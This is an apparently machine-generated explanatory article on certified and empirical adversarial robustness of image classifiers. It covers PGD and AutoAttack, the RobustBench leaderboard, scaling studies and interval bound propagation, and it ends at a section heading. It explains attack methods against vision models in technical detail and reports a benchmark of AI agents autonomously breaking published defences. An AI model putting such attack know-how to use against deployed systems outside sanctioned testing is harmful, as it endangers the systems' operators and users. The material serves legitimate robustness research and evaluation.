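# Certified and adversarial robustness benchmarks for image classifiers, and how margin losses are tested on them

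## What robust accuracy and certified accuracy measure

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Its input is a vector of numbers, with one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel (red, green, blue) for a colour image, so a 32×32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries. Image files store each entry as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale these values to between 0 and 1, so one step of brightness becomes 1/255, which is why fractions with a denominator of 255 are common in this literature.

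Nearly all these classifiers are neural networks. The network computes one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images for which that prediction matches the label.

Training adjusts the network's weights to make a loss small, most often the cross-entropy. A function named softmax first turns the logits z into probabilities, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The loss on an image is the negative logarithm of the probability that its true class y receives:

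loss = −log( exp(z_y) / Σ_j exp(z_j) )

Cross-entropy loss depends only on differences between logits. The margin, which is the logit of the true class minus the largest other logit, determines whether the prediction is correct. For example, if three classes have logits 3, 1 and 0 and the first class is the true one, the margin is 2, the true class gets probability 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. Multiplying all the network's logits by ten raises the margin to 20 and reduces the loss to about two billionths, but every image keeps the same predicted label. A small loss is therefore a poor measure of how far an image could move before its label changes. *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* (Losch, Stutz and colleagues, 2023) shows this on a toy problem with points in the plane, where plain cross-entropy produces an irregular boundary that keeps no margin around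 the points.

The distance to a change of label matters because of adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier err. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the subject to two groups that worked independently around 2013. Biggio and colleagues evaded support vector machines and neural networks by treating the search for a harmful change as an optimisation problem. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". Such changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance, so a test with random noise will mostly miss them.

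### The threat model and its two norms

Measuring robustness requires a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and may do. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard, assumes that the attacker knows the whole network and may add to an image x any perturbation δ from a fixed set. That set is usually a ball, which contains every perturbation whose size is at most the perturbation radius ε, and two measures of size are most common.

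- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry. At ε = 8/255 an attacker may move all 3,072 entries of a small colour image at once, each by up to eight brightness steps.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker may spend it on a few entries or spread it thinly. For scale, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an ℓ2 length of 1 could change one pixel by 255 steps, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8.

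Croce and colleagues use radii from earlier work, chosen so that the true label should stay the same everywhere in the ball. Without that condition, a classifier that kept predicting "3" after the image had been changed into an 8 would count as robust, even though its prediction would be wrong.

### Three accuracies and their order

A classifier f is robust at x if f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ in the ball. Robust accuracy asks for correctness as well. Over n test images x_i with labels y_i,

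robust accuracy at ε = (1/n) × (number of images i with f(x_i + δ) = y_i for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε).

The ball includes δ = 0, so the classifier has to get the clean image right too.

Nobody can check that condition by trying every δ, and there is probably no general shortcut. Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it in a manageable time as networks grow. Croce and colleagues point out that this holds even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore estimate upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy.

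An attack searches the ball for a δ that changes the classifier's answer, typically by following the gradient of the loss. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right both before and after the attack. Because an attack can miss a harmful δ, this share is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that stronger attacks cause more errors and so give a lower, tighter bound.

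Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. A certifier examines the network and the image and either declares the prediction robust at radius ε or declines. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, call a certifier sound if every prediction it declares robust is robust. A complete certifier also produces a counterexample whenever the prediction is not robust. An incomplete one may decline even when the prediction is robust. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and the certifier declares robust.

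The order of the three figures follows from counting. Let C be the set of test images that count towards certified accuracy, R the set that count towards robust accuracy, and A the set that count towards empirical robust accuracy. Soundness puts every member of C in R. Every member of R survives any attack that stays inside the ball, and so belongs to A. Divide the sizes of the three sets by n, and the result is the chain that Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, write down:

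certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

The chain holds only when all the accuracies in it are for the same network, images, norm and ε. It can also fail if the certifier has a bug.

The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy depends on how the network was trained. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained the same architecture with many methods. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at ℓ∞ radius 2/255, a network trained with a certified-training method named SABR reached 77.86% clean accuracy, 65.56% under attack and 63.61% certified. Its robust accuracy therefore lies between the last two figures. The gap of 1.95 points corresponds to 195 of the 10,000 test images, which the attacks did not break and the verifier did not prove safe. A network they trained on attacked images did better on clean images (88.67%) and under attack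 (72.41%), but they put its certified accuracy at roughly zero because their verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. That zero is evidence about the verifier's limits at least as much as about the network. Brau and colleagues note that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network can be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it, and a linear classifier is trivial to certify even if its margins are tiny.

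Some papers use other names for these measures. Mao and colleagues call clean accuracy "natural" and empirical robust accuracy "adversarial". Mangal and colleagues call certified accuracy "verified robust accuracy" (VRA), and Chiron and colleagues call it "certified robust accuracy" (CRA).

Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Suppose an attacker replaces each image x drawn from some distribution with x + δ, choosing δ inside the ball of radius ε by any rule, even at random. If certified accuracy on the original distribution is 60%, accuracy on the altered images is at least 60%. The proof assumes that x + δ has the same true label as x. Accuracy averaged over the attacker's choices is no lower than in the worst case, and even in the worst case the classifier is right at every image that it labels correctly and the certifier approves.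 The result depends mainly on the assumption about labels, which requires that images with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart and that the true label never changes inside a ball. Mangal and colleagues consider this mild, and it is plausible at the usual radii, though nobody can verify it for every photograph.

### Datasets and standard radii

Five collections of images supply almost all the results.

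- MNIST: 28×28 grey images of handwritten digits, with 10,000 test images in ten classes.
- CIFAR-10: 32×32 colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images.
- CIFAR-100: the same format and the same numbers of images, but 100 classes.
- TinyImageNet: 200 classes from ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, where 10,000 validation images usually serve as the test set.
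- ImageNet: about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, with 50,000 validation images that usually serve as the test set.

The norm mostly depends on the certifier. Work that bounds a network's outputs layer by layer uses ℓ∞, as do Mao and colleagues and, later, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026). Work that certifies through the Lipschitz constant, the most by which a network can multiply the distance between two inputs, mostly uses ℓ2. Examples include Losch and colleagues and *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Two of the ℓ2 radii come from an appendix of *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018).

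| Dataset | Norm | Radius ε | Longest change in the ball, in ℓ2 | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 2/255; 8/255 | 0.43; 1.74 | Mao and colleagues; Kaulen and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞ | 1/255 | 0.43 | Mao and colleagues; Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | ℓ2 | 36/255; 72/255; 108/255 | 0.14; 0.28; 0.42 | Losch and colleagues; Hu and colleagues |
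| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 36/255; 1 | 0.14; 1 | Hu and colleagues |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 1.58 | 1.58 | Wong and colleagues |

The common ℓ2 radius of 36/255 for CIFAR comes from Wong and colleagues, who wanted ℓ2 balls of about the same volume as the ℓ∞ balls they had already used. They converted with the rough formula ε₂ = √(d/π) × ε∞, where d is the number of entries in the image. For MNIST, d = 784 and ε∞ = 0.1 give 1.58. They checked this radius against the data and found that the closest two digits are at least 3.24 apart, just over twice the radius. For CIFAR, they report that ε∞ = 2/255 becomes 36/255, but the formula gives that value only with d = 1,024, the number of pixels without the three colour channels. With all 3,072 entries, it gives 62.5/255. Later papers kept 36/255 and added 72/255 and 108/255, so the common ℓ2 scale for CIFAR rests more on convention than on any judgement about what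 people can see.

The fourth column of the table shows why radii in different norms are not comparable. If an attacker moves each of the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR image by 8/255, the change has ℓ2 length √3,072 × 8/255 = 1.74, about twelve times the ℓ2 radius 36/255 (0.14). But the ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255 does not fit inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, because it lets an attacker change a single entry by 36/255. A certificate in one norm does imply one in the other, but a much weaker one. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 36/255 divided by √3,072 (55.4), or about two thirds of a single brightness step.

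Even within ℓ2, the same radius means different things on different datasets. Spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image, an ℓ2 length of 1 changes each pixel's channel values by about 0.66 of an 8-bit intensity level, roughly as much as a length of 36/255 does on CIFAR. Hu and colleagues test ImageNet at 36/255 to match Lipschitz-based papers and at 1 to match papers on randomized smoothing, which certifies by sampling noisy copies of the image. Their larger network for 36/255 has 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy, and its counterpart for radius 1 has 41.0% and 22.4%. They trained separate networks for the two radii, so these results don't show how one classifier's certified accuracy changes with the radius. RobustBench's ℓ2 leaderboard for CIFAR-10 uses ε = 0.5, about three and a half times 36/255, so an attacked accuracy from it is not an upper bound on certified accuracy at 36/255.

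### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. As Brau and colleagues point out, if the network is confidently wrong at x, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images whose predictions match their labels. In use there is no label to check against, so a large certified radius on a new photograph is no evidence that the prediction is correct.

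A certificate also doesn't cover anything outside the ball, and the balls are small. Raising every entry of a CIFAR image by one brightness step is a change of ℓ2 length 0.22, which is already outside a ball of radius 36/255 (about 0.14), though no person would notice it. Rotating or shifting an object usually doesn't change its label either, but, as Mangal and colleagues observe, no norm ball describes the set of rotations of an image. They also report the complaint that the norm-ball model is both too narrow and too broad, because real attackers need not respect a norm and few of them control every pixel. They reply that robustness in the ball is a minimum requirement and that its methods partly carry over to other changes, since one can bound the angle of a rotation instead. Croce and colleagues likewise call it necessary but not sufficient. That seems right, because a failure inside the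 ball exposes a real fault in the classifier, but a pass gives no guarantee about the stickers and printed eyeglasses that have fooled real systems.

### The sampling error of an accuracy

Accuracy is measured on a finite test set, so it has sampling error. If the true accuracy is p and the n test images are a random sample, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy near 60% on 10,000 images, that is about 0.5 points, so a 95% range extends about one point either way. Work on randomized smoothing typically tests only 500 images, 1% of ImageNet's validation set, because each certificate needs so many noise samples. With 500 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 points, and the 95% range extends more than four points either way. Mangal and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to relate accuracy on the test set to accuracy on the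 underlying distribution. This needs no approximation but gives wider 95% ranges, extending 1.4 points either way for 10,000 images and 6.1 for 500.

Comparisons are often more precise than these figures suggest, because both networks are tested on the same images and only the images on which their results differ add noise. Suppose that, out of 10,000 images, 4% are certified only for the first network and 3% only for the second. The first network leads by one percentage point, with a standard error of about 0.26 points, compared with about 0.7 if each network were tested on a separate set of 10,000 images. Few papers publish the counts needed for this calculation.

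The formula also leaves out random variation between training runs, which Losch and colleagues reduce by averaging nine runs with different random seeds. It also assumes that nobody used the test images to choose the network's settings, though Kaulen and colleagues describe this as seemingly common practice in certified training.

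## Measuring robustness by attack: AutoAttack and RobustBench

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the bound is looser when the attack is weaker. For years this made published figures hard to compare, because researchers who proposed a defence usually also chose the attack used to test it and the attack's parameters. Most used projected gradient descent (PGD). AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and RobustBench, the leaderboard built on it, replaced these individual choices with a standard test.

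### Projected gradient descent

Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, then changes the weights to lower the loss. PGD keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the image's pixel values, and changes those values to raise the loss. For an image x with label y and an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, it works as follows.

1. Start at x or at a random point in the ball around it.
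2. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to every entry of the current image. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.
3. Add a fixed step size α to every entry where g is positive, and subtract α where g is negative.
4. Project the result back into the ball: any entry more than ε from its original value returns to the edge, and any entry outside the range 0 to 1 returns to that range.
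5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times. The attack succeeds if it reaches an image that the network labels wrongly.

In symbols, with P for the projection, one iteration is

x_{k+1} = P( x_k + α · sign(g_k) ).

The ℓ∞ step uses the sign of the gradient g because the norm limits each entry separately. A small step s changes the loss by about Σ g_i s_i. If no entry of s may exceed α in size, that sum is largest when each s_i equals α times the sign of g_i. In ℓ2, the best step of length α points along g. If the total change is longer than ε, the projection shortens it to ε.

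Suppose an entry has brightness 100, ε is 8/255 and α is 2/255. If the gradient stays positive, the entry goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and the projection then holds it at 108. If the gradient later becomes negative, the next step lowers the entry to 106.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies several reasons why PGD can miss adversarial examples. The result depends heavily on the step size α, and no single fixed value suits every network. The loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, so an attack with a thousand iterations may be no stronger than one with fifty. PGD also has no rule for adjusting when it stops making progress. The most serious failures come from the cross-entropy loss that PGD usually maximises.

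### Cross-entropy and the difference-of-logits ratio

Let p_i be the probability that softmax gives to class i. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is

∇CE = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i.

Every term of the gradient has a factor that shrinks to zero as the network becomes confident in the true class. For three classes with logits 10, 4 and 2, true class first, the probabilities are about 0.9972, 0.0025 and 0.0003, so the factors are small but usable. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes no predictions, but it reduces the second probability to e^(−600), or about 10^(−261). The smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 10^(−45), so the computer rounds the two small probabilities to 0 and the large one to 1. The gradient is then exactly zero, PGD never leaves its starting point, and the image counts as robust. This is an example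 of gradient masking, in which uninformative gradients make a network hard to attack even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

A better loss would be unaffected by adding a constant to all logits or multiplying them by a positive number, since neither changes the predicted class. Carlini and Wagner introduced the negative margin, −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i), as an attack loss, and it is often called the CW loss. An added constant cancels in the subtraction, but multiplying the logits by 100 also multiplies the loss by 100.

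Dividing by another difference of logits removes the factor. The gap between the largest and second-largest logits won't do as the divisor, because on a correctly classified image it equals the margin, so the ratio would always be 1 and its gradient zero. Croce and Hein therefore divide by the gap between the largest and third-largest. With z_(1) ≥ z_(2) ≥ z_(3) for the sorted logits, the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

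DLR = −( z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i ) / ( z_(1) − z_(3) ).

For logits 10, 4 and 2, this gives −(10 − 4)/(10 − 2) = −6/8 = −0.75. For 1,000, 400 and 200, it gives −600/800, also −0.75. The loss lies between −1 and 0 on a correctly classified image and is positive only when the predicted label is wrong. In the first example, its slope is 1/8 for the second logit, −3/32 for the third and −1/32 for the first, so the attack mainly raises the second logit. Multiplying the logits by 100 divides these slopes by 100 but makes each logit change 100 times as fast with the image, so the gradient with respect to the image stays the same.

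AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which tries to make the network predict a chosen wrong class t:

targeted DLR = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2 ).

The fourth logit keeps the ratio from becoming constant, and it means that the attack needs at least four classes.

Croce and Hein ran PGD and their own adaptive-step version of it on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The best fixed-step PGD left an average empirical robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the CW loss and 50.47% with DLR. The adaptive version left 54.00%, 49.46% and 48.53%. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Switching from cross-entropy to CW or DLR lowered accuracy by four to five points, and switching to adaptive steps lowered it by one or two. CW and DLR gave similar averages, but on individual networks CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR and at most 5 points better.

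### The four attacks and the worst-case score

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the user has nothing to tune.

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** runs for 100 iterations. It starts with a step of 2ε and adds a quarter of the previous movement to three quarters of the new one. At iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 it reviews its progress. It halves the step if fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last review raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved under an unchanged step. After halving, it restarts from the best image found so far. Large early steps search the whole ball, and small late ones refine the best candidate.
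- **Auto-PGD with targeted DLR** uses the same procedure, once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes.
- **FAB**, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. At each iteration it treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat. In ℓ2 the estimated distance to it is (z_y − z_t) / ‖∇(z_y − z_t)‖, a ratio that does not depend on the scale of the logits. The attack breaks an image if the smallest change found has size at most ε. AutoAttack tries nine target classes, because computing gradients for all 1,000 ImageNet classes at every iteration would take too much time and memory.
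- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of the image, looks at the network's scores, and keeps the change if the scores move towards an error. It may query the network 5,000 times per image. Attacks of this kind are called black-box, and attacks that use the network's weights and gradients are called white-box.

An image counts as robust only if the network labels it correctly and all four attacks fail. In practice, each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The final score can't exceed the lowest individual score, and is lower when other attacks break images that the strongest one misses.

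The table gives Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 networks, at radius 8/255 or the almost equal 0.031. One is Madry and colleagues' original adversarially trained network (2018). Another comes from a method that controls the network's level sets, the surfaces on which its score is constant. A third was trained with a penalty on the gradients of its output, and the last, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in each layer.

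| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Figure in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Level-set control | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Gradient penalty | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
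| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

The level-set network shows that the scaling problem occurs outside toy examples. Auto-PGD broke fewer than 2% of the test images with cross-entropy and about 40% with DLR. When Croce and Hein divided this network's logits by a constant, ordinary PGD with cross-entropy became effective too. On the k-winners network, FAB did not lower accuracy and Square Attack was the most effective single attack. Accuracy under the combined attacks was almost two percentage points lower than under any one of them.

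AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one of 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. In the exception, its figure was 0.03 points higher than that of an evaluation that used 180 restarts of 200 iterations each. The reduction exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. Targeted DLR was the most dependable component attack. Its largest shortfall from the best attack on any network was just under 12 points, compared with 89 for cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB.

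These comparisons show that AutoAttack is stronger than earlier attacks, but not how close it gets to the true robust accuracy. That can be checked directly on networks with a certificate. Croce and Hein attacked an MNIST network with a proved lower bound of 93.32% at ℓ∞ radius 0.3. AutoAttack gave an upper bound of 93.96%, a difference of 64 of the 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists a network with 32.24% certified accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, a difference of 40 images. Both networks were trained to be easy to verify, so the gap may be larger for the adversarially trained networks at the top of the leaderboard, which have no useful certificates.

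### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench accepts only classifiers on which a standard attack is likely to work. Croce and colleagues set three conditions.

- The gradient with respect to the input must in general be non-zero. A network that first rounds its input has zero gradient almost everywhere, which stops gradient attacks without moving the decision boundary.
- The network must be deterministic. With random components, the label of a single image can vary between runs, so robust accuracy itself needs another definition, and the noise in the gradients weakens the attacks. Croce and Hein had adapted AutoAttack to such defences by averaging 20 gradients per step, and in seven of nine evaluations the robust accuracy fell more than 10 points below the published figure.
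- Prediction must not involve an optimisation loop, because computing gradients through one is very slow or impossible.

The conditions exclude some effective methods, including randomized smoothing. Croce and colleagues accept this because they know of no standard attack that is reliable on the excluded defences. A submission also needs a public paper and the trained weights, and the organisers use the weights to repeat the evaluation. They may temporarily list a network without its weights, marked as unverified.

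The attack leaderboards cover CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radius 0.5, and ImageNet at ℓ∞ radius 4/255. The CIFAR evaluations use all 10,000 test images, while the project's example command for ImageNet uses 5,000. Separate leaderboards rank networks by accuracy under common corruptions such as fog and blur, which involve no attacker. Each entry also shows whether the network was trained on extra data, which is a clear advantage.

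### Adaptive attacks

A public test can encourage defences that defeat that test but not other attacks. The remedy is an adaptive attack, which someone designs for a particular defence after studying how it works. RobustBench therefore lists both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached, and it ranks defences by the second. Anyone may submit a lower figure.

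AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks have finished. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it should not beat attacks that do. If it succeeds where they failed, the gradients are probably misleading. The rule came from the k-winners-take-all network, whose robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one.

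The warning misses some cases. MeanSparse (2024) is an operator added to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to improve the robustness of each of the three CIFAR networks below. The adaptive attack was Auto-PGD with a smooth approximation of the operator in the backward pass to let useful gradients through.

| Base network | Best known, without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
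|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In each case, a gain of one or two points became a loss. RobustBench does not mark the CIFAR-100 entry as potentially unreliable, although the adaptive attack lowered its score by 2.53 points. A lead of one or two points under AutoAttack alone is therefore weak evidence of greater robustness for any defence that alters how gradients flow.

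An adaptive attack takes an expert's time, so few defences are tested with one. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures whether AI agents can do this work on their own, given published defences and their code. The paper's agent broke 75% of the defences written as clean exercises, but only 13% of those in real research code. With a stronger language model, it broke 54% and 21% respectively. The tests used models from early 2025, and agents have since become much better at long programming tasks, so these rates probably understate what agents can do now.

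### Records and the scaling study

The table compares the best entries dated 2020, the year RobustBench began, with the latest ones. The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ figures come from the leaderboard as of April 2026. The other rows come from the project's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software. That page lists the networks available for download and leaves out a few leaderboard entries.

| Dataset and radius | Best dated 2020: robust (clean) | Latest best: robust (clean) |
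|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 65.87% (91.10%) | 73.71% (93.68%) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 80.53% (94.74%) | 84.97% (95.54%) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 36.88% (69.15%) | 42.66% (75.22%) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 38.14% (68.46%) | 59.68% (78.62%) |

The top score has risen by more than 21 points on ImageNet and by fewer than 8 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet leaders are large recent architectures such as the transformer Swin-L, whereas the best 2020 entry was a convolutional network, WideResNet-50-2. The top two ImageNet networks score 59.68% and 59.56%, a difference of six images if both were tested on 5,000 images, so their order means little. An ordinarily trained network scores zero on both CIFAR-10 lists and on the ImageNet list.

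The CIFAR-10 record belongs to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who asked whether more computing power alone would solve the benchmark. They used adversarial training, which attacks each training image with PGD (ten steps here) before updating the weights. They varied the network from 6 to 316 million parameters and the training set from 5 to 100 million artificial images, which they made with image generators of varying quality. Then they fitted the loss L on attacked test images with a formula of the kind used for language models:

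L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants (α here is not the step size). In the full formula B and E also depend on the quality of the images.

The fits showed that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had seen. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters and about the same training compute, reached 70.69%. The new record network reached 73.71% after training on 500 million samples drawn from 300 million distinct generated images and the original CIFAR-10 images.

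As N and D grow, the first two terms approach zero, leaving only E. For perfect artificial images, Bartoldson and colleagues convert this loss into a robust accuracy of about 90%. They estimate that reaching it would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end GPUs. Their record network needed a little over 10^21 operations, so they are extrapolating across eight or nine orders of magnitude from one family of architectures and one training recipe. The estimate is good evidence that scaling this method will not solve the benchmark soon, but the exact limit on accuracy is much less certain.

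They then investigated why perfect robustness might be impossible. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the record network got wrong, and on average they recognised about 64% of them. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 correctly, human accuracy is 90.46%. Using the human answers and those of the language model GPT-4, they judged 727 images invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. Of these, 39% looked like clear examples of another class, and the rest showed no recognisable object. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy is 79.49% and human accuracy is 96.46%.

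This challenges the benchmark's assumption that the true label stays the same everywhere in the ball. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the assumption seems to fail for about 7% of test images. That figure is rough, since the only human judges were three of the researchers. They also made errors on the unaltered versions of the same images, where they scored about 25 points higher, so perhaps a third of their errors had nothing to do with the attack. The match between the human score and the predicted plateau may be partly luck, because the judges saw images designed to fool one particular network, and a different network would have produced a different set.

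Two years later, in April 2026, the 73.71% network still led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and MeanSparse, built on the same network, was second.

### Is the setting realistic?

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 alters images so heavily that a simple detector would catch the attacked images. They computed the Fourier transform of each image, which measures how much fine and coarse pattern it contains, and trained standard classifiers on the result to separate attacked images from clean ones. They score an attack by multiplying the share of images that fool the network by the share of attacked images that the detector misses.

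Lorenz and colleagues measured how often attacks both fooled their network and escaped detection. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the network on every image, but the better of their two detectors caught every attack, so AutoAttack's success rate was 0%. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, two older attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the network, succeeded 53% and 43% of the time. On ImageNet images reduced to 32×32 pixels, AutoAttack succeeded 11% of the time, and at 64×64 it succeeded 4% of the time, which suggests that detection gets easier as images grow. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the benchmark may steer research away from defences that would be useful in practice.

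The detection results support only limited conclusions. Ordinary PGD also scored 0% on CIFAR-10, so the finding concerns attacks that use the whole permitted change, and AutoAttack is only one of these. Such attacks need not be subtle, because they test whether any change within the ball alters the label. A network that is robust throughout the ball also resists every smaller change inside it. The networks in the experiment had no robust training, so a far smaller change would have fooled them, and the study does not show how detectable attacks on the leaderboard's robust networks are. The study also did not test attacks designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to fool it and the network at once, and Brau and colleagues count detectors among the defences that looked effective until someone tried a better attack.

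RobustBench answers doubts about norm balls more generally, though not in reply to Lorenz and colleagues, by noting that robust networks have proved useful for transfer learning, for interpretability and against other kinds of perturbation. The complaint about realism is fair if someone uses the leaderboard to predict security, but the leaderboard keeps most of its value for comparing worst-case behaviour.

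In *ROBIC*, Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021) criticise measuring robustness at a single, arbitrary radius. They found that accuracy under attack falls roughly exponentially with the permitted distortion D, as accuracy(D) = accuracy(0) × e^(−λD). They therefore report the half-distortion, ln 2/λ, at which accuracy drops to half its clean value. They measure distortion as the root-mean-square change per entry, in brightness steps. On 1,000 ImageNet images, an ordinary ResNet-50 had 77.9% clean accuracy and a white-box half-distortion of 0.10, while an adversarially trained one had 60.8% clean accuracy and a half-distortion of 2.56.

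By their formula, the ordinary network ranks higher at distortions below about 0.04 and the adversarially trained one ranks higher above that, so their ranking is the same at any radius of practical interest. When two networks are closer in robustness, the ranking can depend on the radius.

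## Certified accuracy from bound propagation and complete verification

A failed attack doesn't rule out a harmful change elsewhere in the ball, so a verifier checks the whole ball. For an image with true label y, let z_i = f_y − f_i be the logit difference for each wrong class i. If every z_i stays positive throughout the ball, the prediction stays correct under every allowed change. The verifier therefore computes a lower bound z̲_i on each z_i over the ball and certifies the image if all these bounds are positive. A negative bound can mean either that the image is not robust or that the bound is too loose.

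### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest way to get such bounds is interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, turned into a practical training method. IBP keeps an interval for every number in the network. In an ℓ∞ ball, each input entry starts with the interval from x_j − ε to x_j + ε. For a linear layer with weights W and biases b, the rule is simplest in terms of each interval's centre μ and radius r:

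μ_new = Wμ + b and r_new = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU, the function max(0, z), never decreases, so IBP applies it to the two ends of the interval: [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

A neuron with weights 1 and −2 and bias 0.5 might receive inputs of 0.4 and 0.1, each uncertain by ±0.1. Its output interval then has centre 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 and radius 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the output lies between 0.4 and 1.0. Propagating bounds through the whole network takes about as much computation as running it twice. Gowal and colleagues also fold the subtraction f_y − f_i into the last layer's weights, which gives tighter bounds than computing separate intervals for f_y and f_i and subtracting them.

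IBP is sound, but it ignores how neurons depend on one another. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The difference is always 0, but IBP bounds each neuron between 0 and 1, so it bounds the difference between −1 and 1.

This looseness can prevent IBP from certifying a robust prediction. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert et al., 2022) describes a small network in which the wrong logit minus the right one is never more than −0.3, so the prediction is safe, but IBP can only bound the difference at 0.6. The errors also compound with depth. In the paper's networks, most linear and convolutional layers multiplied the interval radius by 10 to 100, and in networks not trained with IBP, the ReLUs shrank it too little to compensate.

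### Linear relaxation, then branch and bound

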